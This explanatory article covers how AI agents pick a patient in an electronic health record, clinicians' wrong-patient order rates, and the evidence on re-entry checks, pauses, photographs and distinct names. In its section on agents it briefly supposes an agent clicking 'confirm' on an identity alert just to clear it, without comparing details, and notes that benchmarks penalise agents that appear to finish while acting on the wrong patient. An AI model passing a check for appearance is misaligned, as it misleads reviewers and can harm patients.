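# Confirming the patient before acting in an electronic health record: AI agents, ambiguous identifiers and when to stop

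## How an agent chooses a patient in an electronic health record

An electronic health record (EHR) is the software in which a clinic or hospital keeps its patients' charts and orders tests, drugs and referrals. The organisation gives each patient's chart its own identifier, called a medical record number (MRN). Clinicians spend much of the working day in this software. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that physicians spend roughly 27 percent of their time on direct care and the rest on documentation and administrative work.

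Developers hope to hand part of that work to AI agents, which are AI models that carry out a task over several steps instead of answering a single question. A computer-use agent reads screenshots and controls a mouse and keyboard. *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents on insurance approvals, appeals and equipment orders across an EHR, two insurers' portals and a fax system.

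Before any task, the agent has to open the right chart. The instruction "order a potassium test for John Smith, MRN 10482207" gives it a name that many people share and a medical record number (MRN) that should belong to only one chart. It doesn't give a date of birth.

### From the search box to the signature

The agent starts with a search form. In Microsoft's *Find a Patient* (2007), a design guide written in partnership with the National Health Service (NHS) in England, the basic form requires gender, family name and date of birth. Given name and postcode are optional, and a separate area takes a patient number. The sample instruction doesn't include a date of birth, so the agent would naturally search by patient number.

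A mistyped number does no harm if it belongs to nobody, because the search returns an empty list, but if it belongs to another patient, the search returns only that patient, with no sign of a mistake. Microsoft therefore advised users to back up a typed number with one or two other details, unless they had taken it directly from a validated source such as a letter to the patient. An instruction that a busy clinician typed from memory is hardly such a source. The agent can also compare the name, but a name as common as "John Smith" is weak corroboration.

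Searching by name can return too many patients. Microsoft estimated that a search of the national database on family name, gender and date of birth would return more than one person in around 23 percent of cases, which corresponded roughly to the 125 most common family names in England and Wales. A single clinic holds far fewer charts, so a search there should be ambiguous less often, but an agent without a date of birth has less information to narrow the results. Options such as "sounds like" matching, previous names and common misspellings lengthen the list by adding people whose displayed names differ from the one the agent typed.

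For the list of search results, the same guide suggests brief rows when the list is long and fuller rows when it is short, to save scrolling. This layout is sensible, but each row shows the least detail when the agent has the most candidates to tell apart.

*MedCUA-Bench* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a test set of clinical software for agents that see only the screen. At each step, the agent receives the current screenshot, the task, a short history of its own actions and any error message from the last one. It replies with a low-level action, such as a mouse click at a pair of whole-number coordinates. The click doesn't include a name or MRN, so an agent can read the right row, click one row too low and open another patient's chart. The EHR will return no error, because opening that chart is a valid action. In one transcript from the test, an agent looking for a patient called James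 Wilson clicked several times at the search box of OpenEMR, an open-source EHR, and missed the input field. Such a miss wastes a few steps in a search box, but in a list of patients it can select the wrong one.

When a chart opens, a strip of identifying details called the patient banner appears across the top of the window. NHS Connecting for Health, which ran the English programme for common screen designs until 2013, required the banner to show name, date of birth, gender and NHS number, in that order and in a fixed position. Its guidance reserved the banner for records already selected and opened, and recommended leaving it off any screen with information about more than one patient. The banner therefore cannot prevent a wrong selection in the result list, but it is the first place where the error is visible.

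NHS England's *Common User Interface standards* (2019), which include the banner, are now marked "deprecated", and NHS England acknowledges that they are out of date. Commercial products still use such banners. Telstra Health's *Clinical Record Header*, a manual page for the Communicare record system, describes one at the top of every window in a patient's record. It shows a Communicare patient ID and, where the site has configured it, the MRN, so an agent comparing MRNs has to pick the right number.

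Next the agent opens an order form and selects the potassium test. Order forms normally take the patient from the open chart, so nobody enters the name again, and if the agent picked the wrong patient in the result list, the order will be for the wrong patient too. The banner is still visible above the form, and an agent that checks it at this point can easily close the chart and start over. Testing is needed to find out whether agents do check it.

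The last step is the signature. Jiang and colleagues describe agents that queue orders for a physician to review and sign. The physician may not notice that an order is for the wrong patient, since someone who expects an order for John Smith has little reason to stop at one for a different John Smith. Clinicians also enter orders in the wrong chart when no agent is involved. Software can also hold the order until someone has confirmed the patient. Once the order is signed, the laboratory acts on it as written. After that, the mistake can be noticed mainly by someone who still has the original instruction or who wonders why the intended patient's result never arrived.

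### The same order as a structured request

Some agents work without a screen, sending requests through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), the standard interface for exchanging data between health software. Jiang and colleagues note that most commercial EHR vendors support FHIR, and they built their test environment on it, with 100 patient profiles and more than 700,000 records. Their agents send a GET request to read data and a POST request to write it. Yu and colleagues used screenshots because real clinical systems are often closed and proprietary, which limits other kinds of access. An agent in a hospital may have to work through either FHIR or screenshots.

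With structured access, an agent receives characters as text and doesn't need pixel coordinates, but it has to handle a second number for each patient. Under FHIR, every patient, test result and order is a separate record with an internal ID assigned by the server that holds it. The NHS's *Requirements for identifiers in FHIR resources* compares this ID to the primary key in a database and warns that it will differ if the record moves to another server. The FHIR text published by the software company athenahealth states that the ID is unique among records of the same type on one server and never changes there. An MRN is an identifier that also has a meaning outside the server. HL7, the organisation that maintains FHIR, gives the example of a patient record at the address "Patient/23" that carries the identifier 123456. A request that refers to this patient's record has to use 23, while 123456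 serves only to find the record.

The sample task then has three steps:

1. The agent sends a GET request for patients whose identifier is 10482207.
2. It reads the internal ID in the reply; suppose this is 23.
3. It sends a POST request with the potassium order, in which the subject is "Patient/23".

Agents make mistakes at the second step. *GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that turns an agent's failures into short written instructions, which the agent reads before later tasks. The method keeps an instruction only if it fixes more failures than it causes on a set of test episodes. One instruction, which GPT-5.4 wrote while practising on the tasks of Jiang and colleagues, is to treat an MRN as a search key and look up the internal ID before doing anything else. It also lists common failures. Agents requested test results using the raw MRN, S0789363, instead of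 the ID, or using only the digits of an MRN, without its leading S. Some orders named their subject as "Patient/UNKNOWN" or left the space after the slash empty. Agents also sent the lookup and the requests that depended on it together, before the lookup had returned. Moll and colleagues picked this instruction by hand as an illustration, so it shows what kinds of failure occur but is weak evidence of how common they are.

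Most of these requests should fail visibly, since a server is unlikely to hold a patient with the ID "UNKNOWN". The stripped digits are more worrying because each server assigns its own IDs, and if another patient's internal ID matches those digits, the request succeeds and returns the wrong person's data. Moll and colleagues do not report such a collision, but it is possible because the two sets of numbers look alike. Local exceptions make them easier to confuse. For example, the NHS allows the NHS number to serve as the internal ID where a system is the authoritative source for patients, so a shortcut that works on one server may not work on another.

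The corrected procedure can still select the wrong patient, because it takes the ID from the first entry in the reply. That was safe in the test environment, where Jiang and colleagues had given every patient a random number and removed duplicates. It is less safe where several organisations share a server. Health Intersections' *FHIR Ballot Issue* (2012), a blog post on how FHIR should represent identifiers, argues that the MRN works as long as each institution keeps to itself and everyone knows from context who issued the number. This breaks down once a second institution joins the exchange. FHIR therefore stores each identifier with a "system", which records where the number comes from. An agent that searches on the number alone and takes the first entry doesn't check whether the number comes from the right institution.

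This route also has no banner. The lookup returns the patient's name and date of birth, but an order placed afterwards needs to include only "Patient/23". If the agent does not check the name and date of birth when the lookup returns them, nothing later in the task shows them to the agent again.

### What counts as an identity check

In an identity check, the agent compares stated identifiers in the open chart with those of the intended patient before acting. In the sample task, the agent checks that the banner or the lookup reply shows both the name John Smith and the MRN 10482207.

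Yu and colleagues wrote such a check into one version of their OpenEMR task. The agent logs in, clicks the magnifier icon, types "Wilson" as the last name and searches. It clicks the row for James Wilson, born 1958-07-15, and then confirms that the page with his personal details loads with patient ID 1. A second version of the task instructs the agent only to locate "James Wilson" and open his chart, as a senior clinician might. This version omits the date of birth and the confirmation step, so the agent has to check the patient's identity without being told to.

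People also call logging in "verifying identity", but a login only establishes who is using the system. Users of the national database that Microsoft described had to log on with a smartcard and password before they could search. An agent that has passed every such test can still open the record of the wrong John Smith.

The check is meant to confirm that the correct record is open, which is separate from confirming the patient's identity. NHS Connecting for Health called the first purpose "right care" and the second "right patient". Reception staff confirm identity by asking for details and comparing the answers with the banner, but a receptionist who is certain that the man at the desk is called John Smith may still have another John Smith's chart on the screen. An agent working from a written instruction has no patient to question, but it can compare the banner with the details in the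 instruction. The guidance foresaw staff in the same position making this comparison with another set of details, such as those in a letter or on a wristband.

Matching records between databases comes closest to the identity check, because it uses the same details. Software decides whether two entries in different systems describe the same person. *Handle FHIR identifiers and match patient data*, documentation from Redox, a company that connects health systems, recommends using identifiers together with demographic details for this. The identity check instead compares one open record with the patient somebody meant. Even if a hospital matched its records perfectly, so that every John Smith had exactly one chart, an agent could still open the wrong John Smith's chart.

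### Why a wrong click differs from a wrong answer

If a chatbot misstates a potassium level, the reader can correct it by checking the chart. An agent that acts in the wrong chart changes the record people would use to make the correction. Other people also act on that change. In HL7's *Resource ServiceRequest*, the draft definition of the FHIR record for ordering a test or treatment, an active request "represents an authorization to perform the service". The people who perform the service rely on the order for the patient's name.

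An agent that has opened the wrong chart can still carry out the rest of the task correctly. In one task from Jiang and colleagues, the agent checks a patient's latest potassium level and, if it is below a given threshold, orders a replacement dose of 10 milliequivalents (mEq) for every 0.1 mEq per litre of shortfall. Suppose the threshold is 3.5 mEq per litre and the latest value in the wrong chart is 3.1. The agent reads the value correctly, calculates the correct dose of 40 mEq and writes a valid order. A reviewer who checked these steps against the open chart would find no error, even though no clinician intended the potassium for that man and John Smith, the intended patient, has no order.

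Yu and colleagues designed their scoring to catch agents that appear to finish a task while acting on the wrong patient. Their checking program reads the requests that the browser sent and compares what went into the record with what should have. An action against the wrong patient is a critical violation, which carries a penalty of 1.0 and ends the attempt. Clicking a patient's row and then acting without confirming the choice on the personal details page carries a penalty of 0.3. The program subtracts these penalties from 1 for a completed task or from 0 for an incomplete one, with a minimum score of −1. A completed task with one critical violation therefore scores 0, the same as doing nothing, while one whose only fault is an unconfirmed row scores 0.7. As Yu and colleagues word the rule, the 0.3 penalty applies even when the agent clicked the right row.

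## Wrong-patient errors by clinicians: how often they happen and what reduces them

Clinicians were acting on the wrong patient's record long before AI agents could operate the software. Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues (2026) recount three cases in *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification*. A clinician ordered psychotropic drugs for a newborn after mistaking him for his mother, because his name in the system was "MC Jane Doe" ("MC" means "male child"). Surgeons removed a healthy kidney from a man who had the same name as the patient scheduled for the operation. A team let a patient in cardiac arrest die untreated because, during the emergency, someone had mistakenly opened the record of another patient who had a do-not-resuscitate order.

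That order was in the correct patient's chart, but the team was reading another patient's. Researchers have mostly studied wrong-patient orders, which leave a trace in the EHR when someone corrects them. Reading the wrong chart leaves no such trace, so the researchers' figures do not cover cases like this one.

### Counting the errors that clinicians correct

Hospitals long relied on staff to report wrong-patient orders. In 2003 the United States Pharmacopeia, which sets standards for medicines, analysed voluntary reports from 120 institutions and found a mean of nine such orders per institution over seven months, according to the National Quality Forum's *Measure Worksheet*. Most incidents go unreported, however. In a 2011 study that the worksheet also cites, voluntary reports accounted for 4 of 393 adverse events.

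A clinician who notices an order in the wrong chart will usually cancel it and place it again for the right patient. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, searched hospital records for this sequence, which they called "retract-and-reorder" (RAR). The National Quality Forum, an American organisation that endorses measures of healthcare quality, endorsed the resulting measure in 2015. The search has four steps:

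1. The program collects every order and every cancellation in the chosen period.
2. It picks out the orders that a clinician cancelled within 10 minutes of placing them.
3. It checks whether the same clinician placed the same order for a different patient within the next 10 minutes. If so, the sequence counts as one RAR event.
4. It divides the number of events by the number of all orders and multiplies by 100,000.

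If a physician orders a potassium test for the wrong John Smith at 9:00, cancels it at 9:01 and orders it for the right one at 9:03, that is one RAR event. The two orders can differ in details such as dose, which the software may adjust to the patient's weight. The event counts only if nobody acted on the first order before the cancellation. The "clinician" is whoever entered the order, such as a nurse who typed in a physician's spoken order.

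The same sequence can occur by chance, for example when a physician cancels a duplicate order and then orders the same test for the next patient. To find out how many events were real errors, Adelman's team ran the search every 12 hours and telephoned clinicians within 12 hours of the event. The clinicians confirmed a wrong-patient order in 170 of 223 cases, which gives a positive predictive value (the share of flagged events that are real errors) of 76.2 percent. Later interviews confirmed 81 of 100 events at a veterans' hospital system in New York and 188 of 245 at NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital.

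Adelman's group has since described its interview method in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026). Interviewers call within six hours and ask open questions about what happened, so that the clinician does not have to start by admitting a mistake. Two other clinicians then classify each event independently and count any doubtful one as a false alarm, which should keep the positive predictive value from being overestimated. The sampling is less reassuring, because in all three hospital systems the researchers interviewed whichever clinicians they could conveniently reach.

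The 10-minute limits also rest on interviews. At NewYork-Presbyterian, when the cancellation and the new order each took 11 to 30 minutes, clinicians confirmed only 24 of 84 events as wrong-patient errors, so a longer window would add mostly false alarms. Clinicians who catch their own error tend to do so quickly. At Montefiore Medical Center in New York, where Adelman's team first applied the measure, the mean time to cancellation was 1 minute and 18 seconds.

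### What the measure misses

The search finds a wrong-patient order only if the clinician who placed it cancels it and places it again, so it misses errors that nobody notices and errors that someone else catches. The second group may be large. Garrod, Fox and Rutter (2023), in *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry*, reviewed 15 studies, all from the United States. In one of them, pharmacists had cancelled nearly half of the medication ordering errors of all kinds that the researchers identified. Nurses caught some wrong-patient orders because the order did not fit the patient's condition, or because a task they expected never appeared on their list.

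Garrod and colleagues found very little research on how clinicians catch their own errors. Physicians in one study said they usually noticed the mistake when they looked over the order after signing it. No study in the review explained what prompted clinicians to recheck their orders.

Some of the reviewers who assessed the measure for the National Quality Forum doubted its link to harm. One pointed out that it counts only errors that somebody caught and corrected, so its relation to the errors that reach patients is unclear. The developers replied that near misses and harmful errors have the same causes, citing a study of 4,031 patient records in which 247 harmful drug events and 194 near misses had similar origins. If the two kinds of error share causes, a safeguard that prevents one kind should also prevent the other.

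This is a reasonable argument for using RAR events to compare two ways of preventing errors, but the number of uncaught errors remains unknown. The RAR rate can also fall either because clinicians make fewer mistakes or because they notice fewer of the mistakes they make. A randomised trial with RAR events as its only outcome cannot distinguish the two, so the explanation for a lower rate has to come from what the intervention does.

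### How often clinicians choose the wrong patient

At Montefiore, the search found 6,885 RAR events among about 9 million orders in 2009, or 76 per 100,000. Multiplying that count by the positive predictive value gave an estimated 5,246 real wrong-patient orders, or 58 per 100,000. One in six clinicians placed at least one such order that year, and one in 37 hospital patients had an order placed for them that was meant for someone else. Most later studies report the uncorrected rate, so 76 per 100,000 is the figure to compare with theirs.

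Some researchers calculate error rates per order, and others per order session, in which a clinician places one or more orders in a row for the same patient. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, used sessions because a clinician in the wrong chart gets every order in the session wrong, and counting each order would exaggerate the number of mistakes. The choice greatly affects the rate. In *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020) found 186 events per 100,000 orders and 474 per 100,000 sessions among patients without a photograph in their chart at one Boston emergency department.

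| Setting | RAR events per 100,000 | Counted by | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh | 64 | orders | National Quality Forum |
| Veterans' hospitals, New York | 72 | orders | National Quality Forum |
| Montefiore Medical Center, New York | 76 | orders | National Quality Forum |
| Brigham and Women's Hospital, Boston | 95 | orders | National Quality Forum |
| Henry Ford Health System | 113 | orders | National Quality Forum |
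| Five emergency departments, New York | 163 | orders | National Quality Forum |
| Outpatients, large New York health system | about 8 | sessions | National Quality Forum |
| Children's hospitals, Atlanta, before photographs | 32 | sessions | Rzewnicki and colleagues |
| Emergency departments, same New York system | about 160 | sessions | National Quality Forum |
| Inpatients, same New York system | about 185 | sessions | National Quality Forum |

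Within the New York system, the inpatient rate was more than twenty times the outpatient rate. *Leveraging Health IT to Test Solutions That Are Replicable, Scalable*, a page from AHRQ, the US federal agency for healthcare quality research, gives a plausible reason. Outpatient physicians may care for one patient at a time, whereas staff in critical care and obstetrics, where rates were highest, look after several at once. Differences between hospitals are harder to interpret. Rzewnicki and colleagues used a search program that others had already validated, but they could not explain why their own rate was so low.

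Even at the highest of these rates, clinicians place more than 99 percent of orders for the right patient. But they place so many orders that about 600,000 a year in the United States are for the wrong patient, according to an estimate cited by Salmasian and colleagues.

In the telephone interviews, according to Spector and colleagues, interruptions accounted for 80.6 percent of the confirmed errors, and clicking the name next to the intended one in a list accounted for only 10.6 percent. Early researchers, who relied on focus groups and surveys, had thought such misplaced clicks caused most of these errors. Weatherford and colleagues report that a clinician usually switches to a second patient's record to deal with an interruption, then goes back to ordering while that record is still on the screen. The percentages cover only errors that the clinicians themselves had caught, and a misplaced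 click may be harder to notice afterwards than an interruption.

### Alerts, re-entry and forced pauses

In a randomised trial with 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions, Adelman and colleagues assigned each clinician to one of two identity checks or to a control group with neither. Columbia University describes both checks in *Our Impact*, a page on the group's research. The "ID-verify alert" displayed the patient's name, gender and age when the order screen opened, and the clinician confirmed them with one click. The "ID-reentry function" kept the order screen closed until the clinician had typed the patient's initials, gender and age.

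Compared with the control group, the one-click alert lowered the odds of an RAR event by 16 percent (odds ratio 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.98), and re-entry lowered them by 40 percent (odds ratio 0.60, 95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.71). Because these events are so rare, their probability fell by almost the same percentages. The intervals do not overlap, so re-entry very probably worked better. The fall probably reflects fewer errors rather than fewer errors being noticed, because typing a patient's initials is unlikely to make clinicians much worse at noticing mistakes afterwards.

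Part of the difference may come from what each check requires. A clinician can click "confirm" while thinking of something else, but has to produce the patient's initials and age to type them. If the wrong chart is open and the clinician types the intended patient's details, they will not match the chart. The check is weaker if the clinician copies the details from the screen. The trial compared only outcomes, so it does not show how often clinicians entered the details of the patient they had in mind and how often they copied them.

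Re-entry also reduced errors in an emergency department in the Bronx. In *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department*, Lombardi, Gaston-Kim and colleagues (2016) asked clinicians to enter the patient's initials and year of birth at the start of each session. Clinicians could correct a typing error after one wrong entry, but the software blocked the order after a second. RAR events fell by 35 percent, from about 6.1 to 4 a week. The result agrees with the randomised trial but adds little evidence, because the study compared one period with another and eight weeks at four events a week gives only 32 events.

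Lombardi and colleagues found that the typing added 6.2 seconds per session at first and 4.0 seconds for clinicians who knew the system. They report 6.6 seconds for the re-entry function in Adelman's trial. Garrod and colleagues report that some clinicians in the Bronx said they had noticed the wrong patient before the alert came up. Expecting to have to identify the patient may itself have made them look.

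In *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System*, Green, Hripcsak and colleagues (2015) tested a forced pause in five New York emergency departments. A window appeared at the start of every ordering session, and clinicians had to wait 2.5 seconds before they could confirm the patient's identity. Retract-and-reorder (RAR) events immediately fell by 30 percent, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders according to NEJM Journal Watch. The reduction remained when Green and colleagues compared emergency patients with inpatients over the same period. After two years, the rate was still 24.8 percent lower than before the pause was introduced.

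Clinicians often stop paying attention to alerts that they see many times a day, so the two-year figure is encouraging. But Green and colleagues did not assign clinicians at random, and other changes in a department can also affect the rate over two years. The inpatient comparison makes such changes a less likely explanation for the first result than for the two-year result.

Clinicians looked at the verification window for an average of 4.2 seconds, and slightly longer when they reported choosing the wrong patient (4.9 seconds against 4.1). Journal Watch puts the added time at 2.1 minutes per shift. Preventing one retract-and-reorder (RAR) event took 1.5 hours of physicians' time, or almost 1,300 appearances of the window at 4.2 seconds each.

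Whether the pause is worth the time depends on the errors that the measure misses. Clinicians would have corrected most of the prevented RAR events themselves within a minute or two. If the pause prevented only those, spending 1.5 hours to prevent each one would be hard to justify. The case for the pause is that it should also prevent some errors that nobody would have caught, which the study could not count.

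### Names, open records and photographs

Hospitals can also make patients easier to tell apart without adding a step for the clinician. Newborns need a record and a wristband before they have a name, so many hospitals used to name them "Babyboy" or "Babygirl" plus the family name. In 2015 Adelman's group published a two-year study of a newborn intensive care unit that started using the mother's first name in the baby's temporary name, so "Babygirl Jackson" became "Wendysgirl Jackson". Twins and triplets also got a number in front, as in "1Wendysgirl".

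The National Quality Forum summarises the result as a 36 percent reduction in the odds of an RAR event (odds ratio 0.64, interval 0.42 to 0.97). The interval is wide enough that the true effect could be very small, and the researchers compared the same unit before and after the change. A 2017 study covered more than 850,000 orders in newborn intensive care over seven years. The rate was 117.2 per 100,000 orders at the start, 60.2 after the unit introduced re-entry and 45.6 after it added the distinct names. The last fall, of about 24 percent, supports the earlier result, but this study was not randomised either.

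Giving newborns distinct names based on their mother's name is less effective at preventing mix-ups between siblings. In six newborn intensive care units that already used such names, the rate of wrong-patient orders was 66.0 per 100,000 orders for twins and other multiples and 41.7 for single babies. Mix-ups between siblings, whose records share most of their details, accounted for almost all of the difference.

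Another proposal was to limit clinicians to one open patient record at a time. Interruptions cause most of the errors, and having only one record open should give a clinician fewer chances to return to the wrong one. American federal guidance recommended this limit in 2016, based on expert opinion and interviews. Adelman's group then tested it in a randomised trial, published in 2019, with 3,356 clinicians and more than 12 million orders. Half the clinicians could open one record at a time, and the other half could open up to four.

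Limiting clinicians to one open record made no detectable difference to wrong-patient errors. Clinicians restricted to one record had 90.7 wrong-patient sessions per 100,000, and those allowed four had 88.0 (odds ratio 1.03, interval 0.90 to 1.20). The results were equally close in emergency departments, inpatient wards and outpatient clinics. But clinicians allowed four records had only one open in 66.2 percent of their sessions, so the two groups often worked in the same way. The trial is therefore good evidence against imposing a limit, but weaker evidence that having several records open is harmless. Salmasian and colleagues found slightly more errors when clinicians had more windows open, though this may be because busier clinicians open more windows.

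Weatherford and colleagues report that clinicians got around the limit by using a colleague's login or giving orders aloud. Both make it harder to establish afterwards who ordered what for which patient.

Photographs in the patient banner have produced larger reductions, but so far only in observational studies. Salmasian and colleagues analysed 2,558,746 orders from the Boston emergency department, where staff had begun to photograph patients at registration. The rate was 133 per 100,000 orders with a photograph on display and 186 without one. The odds were 28 percent lower with a photograph before adjustment, and 43 percent lower after adjustment for differences between patients, clinicians and shifts (odds ratio 0.57, interval 0.52 to 0.61).

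The adjustment made the effect larger because staff photographed the sickest patients less often and clinicians also made fewer wrong-patient errors with them, which made the group without photographs look better in the raw comparison. Other differences that the team did not record could have biased the result in either direction. The department's overall error rate was flat before the photograph campaign and declined afterwards, as one would expect if the photographs helped. Across all 27.6 million orders in the hospital, the odds of a wrong-patient error were 23 percent lower with a photograph.

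Rzewnicki and colleagues found a similar association among children. They examined 3,414,770 order sessions at three children's hospitals in Atlanta, which included 944 RAR events. The adjusted odds of an RAR event were 40 percent lower when the chart had a photograph (odds ratio 0.60, interval 0.48 to 0.75). The overall rate fell from 31.9 per 100,000 sessions before the programme to 24.3 once it was running everywhere. This replication is valuable because Adelman, who helped develop the RAR measure and co-authored the Boston study, took no part in it.

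The hospitals in Atlanta took no photographs of children under six months, so the study provides no evidence about newborns, who are among the hardest patients to tell apart. Black and Hispanic children were also less likely to have a photograph, so the benefit may be uneven. Rzewnicki and colleagues could not check whether clinicians had looked at the photographs. They do mention eye-tracking studies in which clinicians mainly used the banner to verify a patient's identity, which makes it more plausible that the clinicians had looked.

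A photograph adds no time to the clinician's work. The Boston department spent less than $1,600 on six handheld devices and accessories, and also used staff time for training and maintaining the programme. AHRQ has funded a randomised trial of photographs, but the recommendation that Weatherford and colleagues described in 2026 is still based on a simulation and two large observational studies.

### The guidance in force

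The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has had a safety goal on patient identification since 2002. According to Lombardi and colleagues, the central rule in 2016 was that staff must use at least two patient identifiers when providing care, treatment or services. Since 2019 the Commission has also required hospitals to use distinct methods to identify newborns. In 2026 Weatherford and colleagues still describe actively verifying several identifiers at the point of care as mandatory, but they add that staff make mistakes when doing it and sometimes skip it.

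The identity check in the sample task uses a name and an MRN, so it would meet the rule's requirement for two identifiers. But the rule's wording suits staff who see the patient in person, which an agent never does.

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a US federal agency now called the Assistant Secretary for Technology Policy, publishes guidance on the software itself. Its *Patient Identification* (2025), part of a series called the SAFER guides, is a checklist that hospitals use to assess their own practice. Since 2022, hospitals in a federal payment programme have had to assess themselves against the series every year, but most of the individual practices remain recommendations.

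To revise the checklist, Weatherford and colleagues searched for research published after 2016, found 896 papers and kept 148. They graded each of the 14 recommendations. "Required" means that a law or regulation mandates the practice, and "strong" means that studies have shown an improvement. "Medium" means that the support comes from common sense, expert opinion or reports of accidents. The only "required" recommendation is a process for giving patients temporary unique identifiers when normal registration is impossible.

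Several of the "strong" recommendations concern the selection and display of patients:

- The EHR shows the information needed to identify the patient on every part of its interface.
- Names on neighbouring lines of a list look visibly different.
- Staff photograph patients at registration, and the EHR displays the photograph in several places.
- Hospitals use barcodes or radio tags on wristbands to confirm identity at key points of inpatient care.
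- The organisation monitors patient identification errors.

Warnings when a search returns patients with the same or similar names and biometric identification, such as palm-vein scanning, are both graded "medium". The revised checklist no longer includes the limit of one open record.

The photographs are graded "strong" without a randomised trial, so the grade does not require one. Re-entry of identifiers has the best randomised evidence of any check discussed here, but it is not a separate recommendation among the 14. Columbia University credits Adelman's trial with prompting an earlier recommendation that clinicians enter the patient's initials before signing an order. ONC's *SAFER Guides*, the official page for the series, says the revision also adds material on AI-enabled systems to the guide to organisational responsibilities.

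In one analysis, facilities that identified patients electronically had less than a third as many blood samples in wrongly labelled tubes as those that relied on manual methods. But Weatherford and colleagues warn that a nurse can scan the barcode on a copy of the wristband, away from the bedside. The software then records a correct identification, although nobody has confirmed who is in the bed.

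### Which findings should carry over to AI agents

Colleagues don't interrupt an agent while it is placing an order, so interruptions, the cause of four fifths of clinicians' confirmed errors, should matter much less for agents. Agents also don't get tired at the end of a shift. Misplaced clicks remain possible, and they may make up a larger share of the errors of an agent that clicks by screen coordinates. An agent that handles several patients in one session could also continue in the previous patient's record, as a clinician might after an interruption. Developers can reduce that risk by starting a new session for each patient. Because of these differences, clinicians' error rates are a poor forecast of agents' error rates.

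The one-click alert is the check most likely to lose its value when the user is an AI agent. An agent trying to reach the order form can click "confirm" because the window is in the way. The window puts the patient's name, gender and age into the agent's next screenshot, which may prompt a comparison, but the click does not show that the agent made one. A forced pause helps even less, because it is meant to give a hurried clinician time to look, and an agent gains nothing by waiting 2.5 seconds before it clicks.

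Re-entry should work for an agent only if the details come from the original instruction. The sample instruction gives only a name and an MRN, so if the software asks for initials, gender and age, the agent has no age to enter and will probably read one from the open chart. The entry will then match whichever John Smith it has opened. Even without copying, the initials and gender would be the same for both men, but asking for the MRN from the instruction would separate them. The extra time re-entry takes also matters less for an agent than for a clinician, because it does not use a physician's working hours.

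Photographs help people because people recognise faces they know, but an agent working from a written instruction has no face to compare with the picture. The photograph could still help the physician who reviews the agent's queued orders, if the review screen shows it and the physician has met the patient. Distinct names are more promising for the agent because they change the text that any reader has to compare. They also help the reviewing physician, and they don't require anyone to remember an extra step.

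Hospitals will need a different way to count agents' errors. Spector and colleagues exclude computer-generated orders from their searches, so a hospital that classifies an agent's orders this way would not count them. If the agent works under a physician's login, its orders would appear as the physician's. If a physician rejects an order that an agent has queued, the error would not be counted either, because the retract-and-reorder (RAR) measure requires the same clinician to place and cancel the order. An agent that never notices its mistakes would have an RAR rate of zero, just like an agent that never makes any. To tell them apart, someone has to compare the agent's orders with the original instructions.

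## Patients whose records look almost the same

Comparing an agent's order with the original instruction reveals a mistake only if the instruction fits just one chart. It often fits more than one when different people have near-identical records, which are charts that agree on most of the details shown on screen. If an agent searches for "John Smith" and finds two rows with the same birth date, the rows may belong to two men, or to one man who has a second chart, called a duplicate record. A search that returns a single row isn't always safe, because staff or software may have mixed two people's data in that chart.

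| Situation | What the agent sees | What it should do | May it take the likeliest row? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people with a common name | Rows with different MRNs and usually one other difference | Find an identifier in the instruction that fits only one row, or ask | No |
| Twins, or newborns with placeholder names | Rows with the same surname, birth date and address | Match the MRN and the complete name, or ask | No |
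| Duplicate record | Rows that agree on almost everything except the MRN | Report the pair and ask which chart is in use | Only if records staff have already marked the chart to use |
| Merged chart | One row, with contradictions inside the chart | Stop and report it | There is no correct row |

### Two people with a common name

Many hospitals identify patients by name and date of birth. Harris Health's *Verifying Patient Identification*, a staff alert from a Houston-area health system, lists these as its two identifiers and adds the MRN when patients share both.

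How often patients share both a name and a birth date depends on the number of pairs, which grows much faster than the number of patients. Suppose a hospital has 500 patients with the same name, and their birth dates are spread evenly over 80 years, or about 29,200 dates. They form 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 pairs. Each pair has a 1 in 29,200 chance of sharing a birth date, so the expected number of pairs that do is 124,750 / 29,200, or about 4.3. Any one of these patients has only a 1.7 percent chance of sharing a birth date with another, but the chance that the hospital has at least one such pair is about 99 percent. With around 200 patients of the same name, that chance is about 50 percent.

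Real birth dates aren't spread evenly, and any unevenness makes shared dates more common. The chance that two patients share a date is the sum of the squares of the fractions of patients born on each date, which is smallest when all the fractions are equal. If a name was fashionable for only 20 years, its 500 bearers fall on about 7,300 dates and form about 17 matching pairs instead of 4.3. Placeholder dates have a larger effect. If registration staff entered 1 January 1970 for ten patients whose birth dates nobody knew, those ten would form 45 pairs.

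Harris Health's own figures are higher than an even spread of birth dates would produce. According to Advisory Board (2019), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, the system had 2,833 records for people named Maria Garcia, and 528 of them had "the same birth date". All 528 can hardly have been born on one day, so the figure presumably counts records that share a date with at least one other Maria Garcia. If birth dates were spread evenly over 80 years, there would be about 262 such records. *Advancing a Nationwide Patient Matching Strategy* (2018) reports 2,488 Maria Garcias at a Houston health system, probably the same one, of whom 231 shared a birth date. An even spread would give about 203.

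Clustered birthdays could explain the excess, but so could duplicate charts, since a woman's second chart normally has the same birth date as her first. The 2018 article treats some of the records as likely duplicates and raises the question of how many and which ones. The jump from 231 to 528 is also too large for the number of extra records, so the two counts may use different definitions. The counts are good evidence that such collisions are common in a large system, but they don't reliably show how much clustering adds. Across all names, Harris Health had 138,000 cases in which two or more patients shared a first name, last name and birth date.

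Most patients who share a name differ in some other visible detail of their records. KFF Health News' *The Case of the Two Grace Elliotts* describes a hospital in Florida where Grace A. Elliott, aged 81, arrived for a shoulder replacement and a registration clerk opened the account of Grace E. Elliott, aged 31. The younger woman, who lived in California, got a bill for $1,170 and spent nearly a year getting rid of it. An agent whose instructions included the patient's date of birth could have prevented this by comparing it with the one on the account.

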